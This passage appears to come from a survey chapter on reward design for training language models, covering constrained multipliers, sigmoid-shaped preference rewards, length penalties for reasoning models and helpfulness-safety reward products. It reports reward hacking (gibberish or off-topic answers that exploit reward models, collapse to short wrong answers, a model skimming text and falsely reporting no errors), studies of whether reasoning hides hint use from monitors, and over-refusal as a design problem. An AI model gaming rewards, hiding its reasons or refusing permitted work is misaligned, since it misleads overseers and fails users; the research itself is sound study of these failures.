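They made three changes to stabilize the method. They passed each multiplier through a sigmoid, which keeps the weight on each signal between 0 and 1, and set the KL term's weight to 2 minus the sum of those weights. If both signals stay far below their thresholds for long enough, the KL term's weight falls towards 0 and it barely restricts the policy. They also reduced the momentum in the multiplier updates, because otherwise a signal's weight stayed high for too long after the policy had met that signal's threshold. Finally, they calculated the shortfall from the rewards the policy had earned instead of the critic's estimates, which are inaccurate early in training.

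### At least, at most or exactly the threshold

Moskovitz and colleagues compared three ways of using the thresholds with two methods that use fixed weights.

| Method | What training maximises | Condition on each signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Weighted sum of the signals, with a limit on KL | None |
| Fixed weights on targets | Minus the squared distance from the thresholds | None |
| At most | Weighted sum of the signals | At or below the threshold |
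| At least | Closeness to the starting model | At or above the threshold |
| Exactly | Closeness to the starting model | At the threshold |

The "at least" and "exactly" versions scored highest on the task metric, with "exactly" slightly ahead at the end. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points.

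The "at most" version, the closest to an ordinary cap, did worse than the other two. It kept both signals below their thresholds, but its objective rewarded the policy for raising the same quantities that the conditions held down. In one of its runs, the multipliers and the signals swung widely throughout training, as in the robot example. Averages over several runs can hide such swings.

The "at least" version let the intent score keep rising past its threshold, which may be why it performed slightly worse. When a signal passes its threshold, the multiplier only removes the reward for raising it further. Rewarding the other signal can still raise it, because the two rise together. In the "exactly" version, a weight can become negative, so the policy loses reward for overshooting, much as an agent with a target band loses points for too much food.

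Moskovitz and colleagues also lowered and raised both thresholds by 10%. With lower thresholds, the task metric improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds, training neglected the KL term and pushed the signals beyond the point where they helped, so the metric ended up lower. This happens because the multiplier keeps growing if the policy can't reach a threshold, and the method turns back into plain maximisation of the proxies.

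Longer training also favoured the thresholds. When the researchers extended the fixed-weight and "exactly" versions from 128,000 steps to 384,000, with three runs each, the "exactly" version was more stable. The signals keep rising throughout training, so fixed weights suit the training length for which the designer tuned them.

All these methods need some access to the task metric, because a designer can't tell from the proxies alone where they stop being useful. With a single proxy, a designer who can check the metric now and then could stop training when the metric starts to fall. With two, one proxy may stop being useful while the other still has room to improve, so no single stopping time suits both.

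Finding the thresholds in separate runs takes a lot of computing, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search within one run of 256,000 steps. The search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, trains towards a pair, checks the metric and replaces the worst pair. It performed well with much less computing, although in one example it stopped at a local peak. They caution that few pairs of thresholds were achievable on this task, so one of the first three could easily have been good already.

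### Flattening the top of one score

Fu and colleagues limited a single reward model's score directly, in the same experiments that led to their finding about very large rewards and the critic. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Their task metric was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the trained model's answer better than the starting model's. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders.

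When the raw score was the reward, the proxy rose and the win rate collapsed. One model trained this way responded to a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with a nearly meaningless string of technical and celestial words. Another was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, but it praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

The researchers first tried a fixed ceiling on the score, such as 5. Lowering the ceiling reduced the hacking, as did raising the weight on the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. Both changes lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate.

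The right ceiling differs from one reward model to the next, and any ceiling treats every point below it as equally valuable. Fu and colleagues' own method, Preference As Reward, deals with both problems:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

r_ref is the reward model's score for an answer that the starting model gave to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is the preferred one. Subtracting r_ref also puts most answers early in training near the middle of the S-shaped curve, where it is steepest.

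| Lead over the reference answer | Reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 |

The same curve without the subtraction did much worse. If a reward model gives typical answers a score of 6, the curve turns that into about 0.998, so a better answer gets almost no extra reward. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

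The flattening also gives the KL penalty more force. Fu and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.005. If an answer's lead over the reference grows from 4 points to 10, the raw score rises by 6, and an extra divergence of 1,200 would cancel the gain. After the sigmoid, the gain is only 0.018, and an extra divergence of 3.6 cancels it.

They also prove that rewards smaller than 1 at every token keep the variance of the return below 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor of 0.999, this limit is a million, so their measurements of the critic are much better evidence. The critic's errors were smaller and steadier with the sigmoid.

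### Seven other remedies

Fu and colleagues compared Preference As Reward with seven existing methods after one pass through the training data. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and are corrected for answer length.

| Method | How it changes the reward | Win rate (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0 | 899 |
| Raw score | No change | 0.1 | 2,008 |
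| ODIN | Learns length and quality separately, uses only quality | 0.0 | 3,672 |
| Reg | Adds a squared penalty when training the reward model | 0.0 | 1,868 |
| Clip | Limits the score to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Meanstd | Subtracts the running average, divides by the running standard deviation | 0.03 | 3,183 |
| LSC | Takes the logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6 | 1,556 |
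| WARM | Averages the parameters of five reward models | 60.7 | 1,073 |
| Minmax | Rescales the score by the lowest and highest seen so far | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| Preference As Reward | Takes the sigmoid of the lead over a reference answer | 70.8 | 1,207 |

ODIN produced the longest answers of all, although it is designed to remove the reward for length.

Clip's failure is surprising because it limits the reward at both ends, and a fixed ceiling had helped. One possible reason, inferred from the formula and not tested in the experiment, is that Clip's limits move with the policy. If typical answers score 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the upper limit is 3. If training pushes typical answers up to 10, the limit becomes 11, and an answer that scores a point above average still earns a point more. With a fixed ceiling of 5, all answers that score above 5 earn the same reward, so the policy has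 no reason to push further. A running average over a long history would also rise, but more slowly.

Meanstd has the same weakness. At any given moment it only shifts and rescales the score, so it cannot change which answers get higher rewards. Minmax also only rescales the score, yet it did well, probably because the range between the lowest and highest scores so far can only widen. If that range doubles, each point of score counts half as much, while the KL penalty keeps its full weight. Minmax would then automatically strengthen the penalty relative to the score as scores became more extreme.

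### Hacking that comes later

Fu and colleagues then trained with the three best methods for a second pass through the data. The win rates of Minmax and WARM fell, while that of their own method, Preference As Reward, stayed high. They say their method delays reward hacking but does little to raise the peak win rate. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays near its peak for longer, so the designer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right time. The levelling of the reward curve is also a rough signal to stop, and it requires no outside evaluation.

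The sigmoid cannot fully prevent hacking because it never becomes completely flat. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated preference tracked the win rate only up to about 0.8. An answer reaches 0.8 when it scores 1.4 points above its reference, and it can still earn up to another 0.2 beyond that, where the estimate is unreliable.

Two of the authors compared 200 pairs of answers themselves to check the automatic judging. They preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of pairs, and the judge model, GPT-5-nano, preferred it in 68.5%. This similarity supports the win rates, though the two raters knew the method's purpose and agreed with each other on only 78% of pairs.

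The sigmoid's benefit varied between models and training algorithms. On a second dataset, the win rate of the larger Gemma 2 9B fell to zero with the raw score and PPO, a standard algorithm with a critic, but the sigmoid kept training stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either. Under GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen did slightly better with the raw score (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%). Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that the method works largely by stabilizing the critic.

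The GRPO arithmetic suggests another reason. GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt. Fu and colleagues' version subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three answers lead their reference by 6, 7 and 8 points.

| Lead over the reference | Raw score after GRPO's scaling | Sigmoid reward | Sigmoid reward after GRPO's scaling |
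|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.22 | 0.9975 | −1.37 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.9991 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 0.9997 | 1.00 |

The sigmoid makes the rewards nearly equal, but dividing by their tiny spread separates them again, so the best answer is reinforced almost as strongly as it would be with the raw score. A fixed ceiling below all three scores would make the rewards identical, and no answer would be reinforced. This matters because GRPO and its variants are now standard in language-model training, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026).

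Fu and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without a reward model. It reached about 74% on Llama 3.1 8B, well above GRPO with the sigmoid. On dialogue data like this, a designer may be able to avoid the problem by not using a learned reward.

### Later tests of thresholds

Dai and colleagues applied the threshold method of Moskovitz and colleagues to a single learned reward. They trained Alpaca-7B, using a gold model in place of people and proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The constraint held the proxy score close to its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. They concluded that the proxy's value alone may not be enough to show where overoptimization begins. They also found that the method made training less stable.

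A policy can meet a threshold on the average score in different ways. If the threshold is 3, all its answers could be sound and score 3, or half could score 0 while the other half score 6 by exploiting the reward model. Even a limit on each answer's score would not separate good answers from bad ones with the same score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and an invented argument that a flawed evaluator scores equally.

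Dai and colleagues therefore limit the kind of answer instead of the score. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its own training data. When the policy picks a token that this data doesn't support, the training program gives that choice the lowest possible value and leaves the value of supported choices alone. Of the six methods they tested, this one reached the highest gold score with all three proxy sizes, and it still worked at divergences where a KL penalty had failed. It still needs a good reward model, because it assumes that the model is right about answers similar to its training data.

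Other researchers have kept the multipliers but changed what they control. *IR³* (2026) splits the reward that a trained model appears to follow into a clean part and a part that comes from hacking, then sets a ceiling on the average of the hacking part. The multiplier rises when hacking exceeds the ceiling and falls when it doesn't. This avoids searching for a turning point, since less hacking is always better, but it depends on separating the two parts correctly. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the swinging multipliers with a method in which the final policy converges, not only the average policy.

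The question of how far to train also has a partial answer that doesn't involve the reward's value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

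σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit.

More data raises the limit slowly. If pM is 1,000, the logarithm is 7.6 and the limit is 3.9σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9 and the limit is 4.45σ, an increase of 14%.

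Aouad and colleagues checked the shape of this law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score and fitted better than the alternatives they tried, both for best-of-n and for a method that raises the probability of high-scoring answers. They recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with log(pM). A designer could raise the limit as the preference data grows, but would still need to check the initial limit against the task metric, because p is hard to know for a real set of prompts.

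## Length penalties for reasoning models

Developers who train a model on maths problems usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought to work through the problem, check its steps and try other approaches. A correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000 (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*). If an extra check catches one error in a hundred, a policy that always checks earns a higher return, however many tokens the checking takes.

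Reasoning models write long answers even to trivial questions. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for the sum of 1 and 1. It wrote more than a page about apples, fingers, binary numbers, Peano's axioms and Roman numerals before answering 2. Long answers keep users waiting and use a lot of computing, since part of the work grows with the square of the length. Arora and Zanette suggest that a company could even lose money by serving such a model.

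### Charging correct answers for their length

Arora and Zanette's reward is

reward = correct × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, σ is the sigmoid, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the model's current correct answers to the same problem. Suppose the mean is 4,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 1,000. With α = 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.95 if it has 2,000 tokens, 0.80 if it has 4,000 and 0.65 if it has 6,000. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so even a very long correct answer scores higher.

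Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under this reward is always right, provided that the model can represent any policy and every problem has a correct answer it could write. Real models sometimes fail, so a shorter but less accurate method can get a higher average reward. In the example, a method that takes 6,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time averages 0.58, while one that takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 70% of the time averages 0.67.

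They trained two models on 3,200 maths problems for 100 steps, with eight answers per problem. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy and average length on three tests of increasing difficulty.

| α | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 | 55.7%, 13,173 |
| 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
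| 0.05 | 92.7%, 943 | 92.3%, 3,259 | 56.0%, 10,768 |
| 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

With α = 0.1, answers on MATH-500 became 30% shorter and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Answers shortened most on easy problems, but accuracy also fell most there. At α = 0.4, the model got 18% of the school problems wrong, compared with 7% before training. The AIME scores come from only 30 problems and show no clear trend.

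Answers also became 11% to 17% shorter without a penalty (α = 0). Arora and Zanette suspect this happened because the models had never had reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) adds that training with a small limit on total text may itself teach a model to write less. Some of the savings that researchers credit to length penalties may therefore have other causes.

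The mean in the formula changes as the model trains, as the limits of the Clip method did. Once typical answers shrink from 4,000 tokens to 2,000, an answer of 2,000 tokens is average, and the reward again favours shorter ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward. At first, the total reward rose while training accuracy fell. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 83.9% to between 74% and 78%, depending on α.

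### How group normalisation hides the size of a penalty

Most researchers in this area train with GRPO, but Arora and Zanette deliberately left out its division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every answer in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so under GRPO the shortest answer scores

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3, or about 1.73

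α has cancelled out, so halving the penalty changes nothing in that group. When Arora and Zanette put the division back, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

The same problem occurs with wrong answers if the formula penalizes their length. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens and the model writes four answers.

| Length | Reward if all four are wrong | Score after normalisation | Reward if only the longest is correct | Score after normalisation |
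|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.01 | 1.34 | −0.01 | −0.55 |
| 2,000 | −0.02 | 0.45 | −0.02 | −0.58 |
| 3,000 | −0.03 | −0.45 | −0.03 | −0.60 |
| 4,000 | −0.04 | −1.34 | 0.96 | 1.73 |

If all four answers are wrong, the average is −0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0112. Training then strongly encourages the shortest wrong answer and discourages the longest, which may have been the most serious attempt. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the shortest and longest answers would score only 0.015 and −0.015. A penalty 100 times smaller would give the same normalised scores. When one answer is correct, its reward mostly determines the standard deviation, and the length of the wrong answers hardly matters.

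The push towards brevity does not weaken as the answers become closer in length, since lengths of 1,001 to 1,004 tokens also produce scores from 1.34 to −1.34. If the standard deviation is computed from the same group, the scores are bounded. In a group of two, answers of different lengths always score 1 and −1, and no score in a group of 16 can reach 4. Lee and colleagues describe the scores as growing without limit when lengths converge, which can't happen in this case.

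Groups in which every answer is wrong are most common on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, every answer is wrong in 41% of groups of four and about 3% of groups of 16.

### Collapse to short wrong answers

Penalising wrong answers for length can be a mistake even without normalisation. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) describes the simplest formula, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts a fixed amount per token from every answer. It warns that a large penalty may make the model collapse into short, incorrect answers. Suppose the penalty is 0.00005 per token, and a hard problem takes 10,000 tokens for a 30% chance of success. Trying earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on average, and giving up at once earns about 0, so the model does better by giving up, like the walking robot that falls to stop losing reward. If the penalty applies only to correct answers,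 trying earns 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 on average, which is better than giving up.

Lee and colleagues compared 11 reward formulas by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 answers. One formula subtracted 0.3 × length/8,192 from the reward of every answer, right or wrong. After 400 steps it seemed to work, since the model used 41% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, accuracy was 68.0% and the average answer had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 561. The model solved none of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 test.

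They report that every formula with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of only 0.01. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. As printed, the formulas in the test of weights penalize a short wrong answer more than a long one, which is the opposite of what the explanation assumes. Another formula that collapsed gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length.

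Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, also combined group normalisation with a length penalty that applies to wrong answers. They report one unstable run, which succeeded when they restarted it. Their runs lasted at most 480 steps, and their program skipped problems that gave no training signal, which may have removed many of the groups in which every answer was wrong. Penalising wrong answers for length therefore looks risky, but it does not always cause a collapse.

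### Charging only correct answers

Lee and colleagues also trained the model twice with a length bonus that only correct answers could earn, changing only the random seed. One run ended with 84.4% accuracy and 59% fewer tokens, while the other collapsed to 59.6% accuracy and 591 tokens. Removing the penalty on wrong answers doesn't affect groups in which every answer is correct, where normalisation still strongly rewards the shortest answer.

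Their own method, ACOER, adds two controls to the correct-only bonus.

- It measures each answer against a budget, set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers and never below 512 tokens.
- It raises the weight of the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% if accuracy has dropped by 2 points over the last 100 steps.

ACOER ended at 88.4% accuracy with 62% fewer tokens. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results come from a single run, which isn't enough to show that ACOER avoids the collapse that occurred in one of the two simpler runs.

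Giving wrong answers a reward of zero has a different effect from leaving them out of training. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from a reward of 1 for a correct answer of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else. When the researchers removed all the wrong answers, training could only compare short correct answers with long correct ones, and after about 400 steps the model stopped reasoning and wrote very short outputs. When they instead removed every answer over 4,000 tokens, nothing discouraged overlong answers any more, and the model began to write them, nearly all of them wrong. Similarly, Nohara and colleagues found that a model's answers became longer under a method that trains only on the shortest 8 of 16 answers.

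In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training only on problems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts caused a collapse. Training on easier problems was stable, and the resulting model did about as well on hard tests as one trained on the full set.

### Starting the penalty late

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, apply a "lazy" penalty only when the answer is correct, training accuracy is already improving steadily, and the answer is longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set margin. If the shortest correct answer has 1,000 tokens and the margin is 500, an answer of 1,400 tokens is not penalized. The margin removes the incentive to cut the last few tokens.

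On logic puzzles, answers were 40% shorter and the score rose by 14 points. On maths problems, answers were 33% shorter and performance held steady. Both percentages are based on average lengths over all of training, including the early steps before the penalty starts, so they understate how much shorter the final model's answers are.

### A hard limit on tokens

The crudest length penalty gives zero reward to any answer that exceeds a limit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that a limit of 8,192 tokens made answers 71% shorter on average and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 24.8%, because more than 75% of the model's answers to those problems had exceeded the limit.

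Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, argue that the training algorithm causes these losses, not the limit. When they began training with a limit, all 16 answers earned zero on nearly half of the problems. They made three changes:

- dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of problems instead of each group's
- skipping problems on which all the answers earn the same reward
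- loosening the cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability, because it was blocking words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

The four wrong answers in the earlier table show why the first change helps. If the whole batch has a standard deviation of 0.45, their scores run from 0.03 to −0.03 instead of from 1.34 to −1.34.

With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter model kept its original accuracy while shortening its answers by over 70%. Liu, Dong and colleagues then tried more elaborate length penalties with the same recipe. These shifted the balance between accuracy and length but did not improve the trade-off.

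### A coefficient that adjusts itself

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, set a target length and let training find the weight, using the same kind of multiplier that Moskovitz and colleagues used for dialogue. A correct answer starts at 1 and a wrong one at −1, and the reward can't leave that range:

reward = ±1 − λ × max(0, length/target − 1), limited to between −1 and 1

With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9. A wrong answer gets −1 at any length because the reward cannot go below −1, so the length penalty affects only correct answers. After each step, λ rises if the average answer is longer than the target and falls if it is shorter.

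During training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, λ peaked around step 150 and was near zero by step 450. Average accuracy on four competition tests rose from 33.1% to 33.9%, and answers became 63% shorter. With λ fixed at 0.1, accuracy was 31.5% and answers were 58% shorter.

The self-adjusting weight helped less when the target was tight. For a 4-billion-parameter model with a target of 8,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 70.1% with the self-adjusting weight and to 69.9% with a fixed one. A self-adjusting weight can meet a target, but the designer still has to choose a target that allows enough tokens for the reasoning. Li and colleagues also kept the group normalisation, so when every answer in a group is correct, the size of λ makes little difference as long as it is above zero.

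### Limits that depend on difficulty

A single length limit is too generous for easy problems and too strict for hard ones. LASER-D, a method by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, gives a correct answer 1 point, plus a 0.5 bonus if it is within a target length. A correct answer over the target length loses only the bonus, whereas under a hard limit it would score the same as a wrong one.

The program sorts problems by how many of the model's eight answers are correct: at least six for easy, three to five for medium, and fewer for hard. Every 20 steps or so, it measures answer lengths on a sample of about 500 problems and picks the shortest target that satisfies

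share of answers within the target × minimum number of correct answers ≥ 1

The minimum number is 6 for easy problems, 3 for medium and 1 for hard. The target therefore has to cover only a sixth of the answers to an easy problem but all the answers to a hard one, up to the program's limit of 16,384 tokens.

On four maths tests, training with a length target adjusted for difficulty raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 56.9% to 60.3% and shortened its answers from 10,177 tokens to 3,520. A fixed target of 4,096 tokens gave 58.7% accuracy and 3,636-token answers, so adjusting for difficulty added a little accuracy at about the same length.

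| Method | Parameters of the model | Accuracy before and after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus, correct answers only (two runs) | 1.7 billion | 88.8% to 84.4%, 88.8% to 59.6% | −59%, −89% |
| ACOER | 1.7 billion | 88.8% to 88.4% | −62% |
| Lazy penalty, maths | Not comparable | Unchanged | −33% during training |
| DLER | 7 billion | Unchanged | Over −70% |
| LEASH | 1.5 billion | 33.1% to 33.9% | −63% |
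| LASER-D | 1.5 billion | 56.9% to 60.3% | −65% |

The rows use different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Li and colleagues directly compared LEASH with a variant of LASER-D on the same four tests. The LASER-D variant scored higher (34.6% against 33.9%) but used more tokens (7,366 against 5,873).

### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Shorter answers can also be more accurate. For their ICML 2026 paper, Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with length penalties of different types and strengths, then compared accuracy with average answer length on four maths tests and two coding tests. In many cases, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with answers averaging about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% with answers averaging over 12,000. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 64,000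 tokens per answer did not remove the pattern, so the long answers were not failing just because they hit the limit.

Nohara and colleagues explain the peak by sampling many answers to each problem and looking at the most common one. Here is an invented example with two problems and ten attempts at each.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
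| Shorter answers | 9 right | 3 right, 5 share one wrong answer | 60% | 1 of 2 problems |
| Longer answers | 6 right | 4 right, 6 different wrong answers | 50% | 2 of 2 problems |

In these experiments, the most common answer was correct on more problems as length grew, even where average accuracy had stopped rising, but individual attempts differed from that answer more often. A user who asks once is better off with the model that reasons at medium length, while one who takes a majority vote over many attempts may prefer the model that reasons longer.

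The hardest test, AIME 2025, was an exception. Two of the models became more accurate all the way up to the longest answers, and one rose from 27.4% to 35.6%. The best length depends on the problem, so a penalty tuned on easy problems can be too strong for hard ones.

### Whether shorter reasoning still reflects what drove the answer

Length penalties change how models reason as well as how much they write. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to label the steps in their trained model's reasoning, and found that the share of backtracking steps fell from over 30% to just above 10%. Lee and colleagues warn that shorter reasoning can reduce transparency. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need that reasoning to be faithful, meaning it reflects what drove the answer.

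In a common test, the model answers each multiple-choice question once without help and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, testers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

An early test of models trained with Arora and Zanette's length penalty measured faithfulness by searching their reasoning for words from the hint, such as "Stanford" and "professor". By this measure, stronger penalties made the models less faithful. Other researchers later questioned the measure, because a model can write that the professor favours B, say that it will think for itself, and then choose B anyway. They had a language model count reasoning as faithful only if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. By this definition, the same models became more faithful as the penalty grew.

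The researchers also trained two models of their own, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, using Arora and Zanette's formula without group normalisation. They used 2,400 maths problems, eight answers per problem and coefficients including 0 and 0.4, then tested the models on 5,000 questions with hints. Faithfulness rose with the coefficient and with the number of training steps. This may be because short answers were already more faithful before training and the penalty made them more common. This effect accounted for only about 41% of the rise at the strongest setting, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

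The test counts only questions on which a model switches to the hinted option, so each model is judged on a different set. Moving the hint elsewhere in the prompt also changed the results considerably. These results do not yet show that length penalties make reasoning more honest, but they give little support to the fear that the penalties make models hide their reasons.

The same researchers found a clearer drawback in a spelling test. They gave Qwen3-4B a text of 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked it to count the errors. The original model checked word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 steps of training with α = 0.4, it was right in 84. In half of its failures, it had skimmed whole paragraphs and reported no errors. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it went back to checking every word.

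## Weighing helpfulness against safety in chat models

Arora and Zanette's reward multiplies correctness by a length factor, so brevity can't make up for a wrong answer. Developers of chat models face a similar choice about how to combine helpfulness with safety. Answering every request is helpful but sometimes dangerous. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that refusals count as harmless even when they help nobody. A model that refused every request would therefore do no harm but be useless.

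### Sum, product and limit

Suppose a full answer to a user's question would help someone commit a crime, but a partial answer would be harmless. Graders score each possible answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. The designer can take a weighted sum of the scores (here 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety), multiply them, or pick the most helpful answer whose safety is at least 0.5.

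| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product | Helpfulness under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | Not allowed |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The harmful answer wins under the sum, and the partial answer wins under the other two formulas. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the partial answer also wins under the sum, by 0.72 to 0.70. But the weight at which the winner changes depends on the question. If the best safe answer had a helpfulness of only 0.2, the harmful answer would win until the safety weight passed 0.44.

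With a safety weight above 0.5, a weighted sum always ranks a completely safe answer above a completely unsafe one, but a very high weight makes the model too cautious. For example, at a safety weight of 0.8, an answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.8 scores 0.84, which is less than the partial answer (0.92) and barely more than the refusal (0.82). Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives the same answer 0.8 and ranks it first. A product therefore still lets helpfulness make up for lower safety, except when safety is 0.

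The product also has a weakness, because a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0 would tie with the harmful answer at 0, just as a parked car ties with a crashed one when a driving score is multiplied by 0 for either failure. A low score for refusals also makes grading errors more dangerous. If the safety grader wrongly gave the harmful answer full marks one time in five, that answer would average 0.2, twice the refusal's 0.1 but still far below the partial answer's 0.6.

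### Safe-completions

OpenAI has used the product in training its chat models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5. For each answer to a safety-related prompt, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 if the answer follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates the policy, and in between for minor violations. Helpfulness is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's underlying goals in another way, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. A good refusal can therefore earn much more than 0.1.

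OpenAI's earlier method, refusal training, rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. That decision depended heavily on how the user phrased the request. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained this way, for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like a technical exercise but refused when slightly different wording made the intent look more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request read like a technical exercise. It pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

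The new method evaluates an answer by what it would make possible. For example, a broad overview of common car-theft methods is acceptable, but instructions are not. Intent matters only when the user states a plan to cause harm, in which case the model should refuse to give even general information.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods in a pair of models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Another model graded four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. In the controlled pair, the new method improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the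 lowest score and a refusal with useful alternatives can get up to 3.

Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Answer rated more helpful than the other model's |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
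| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

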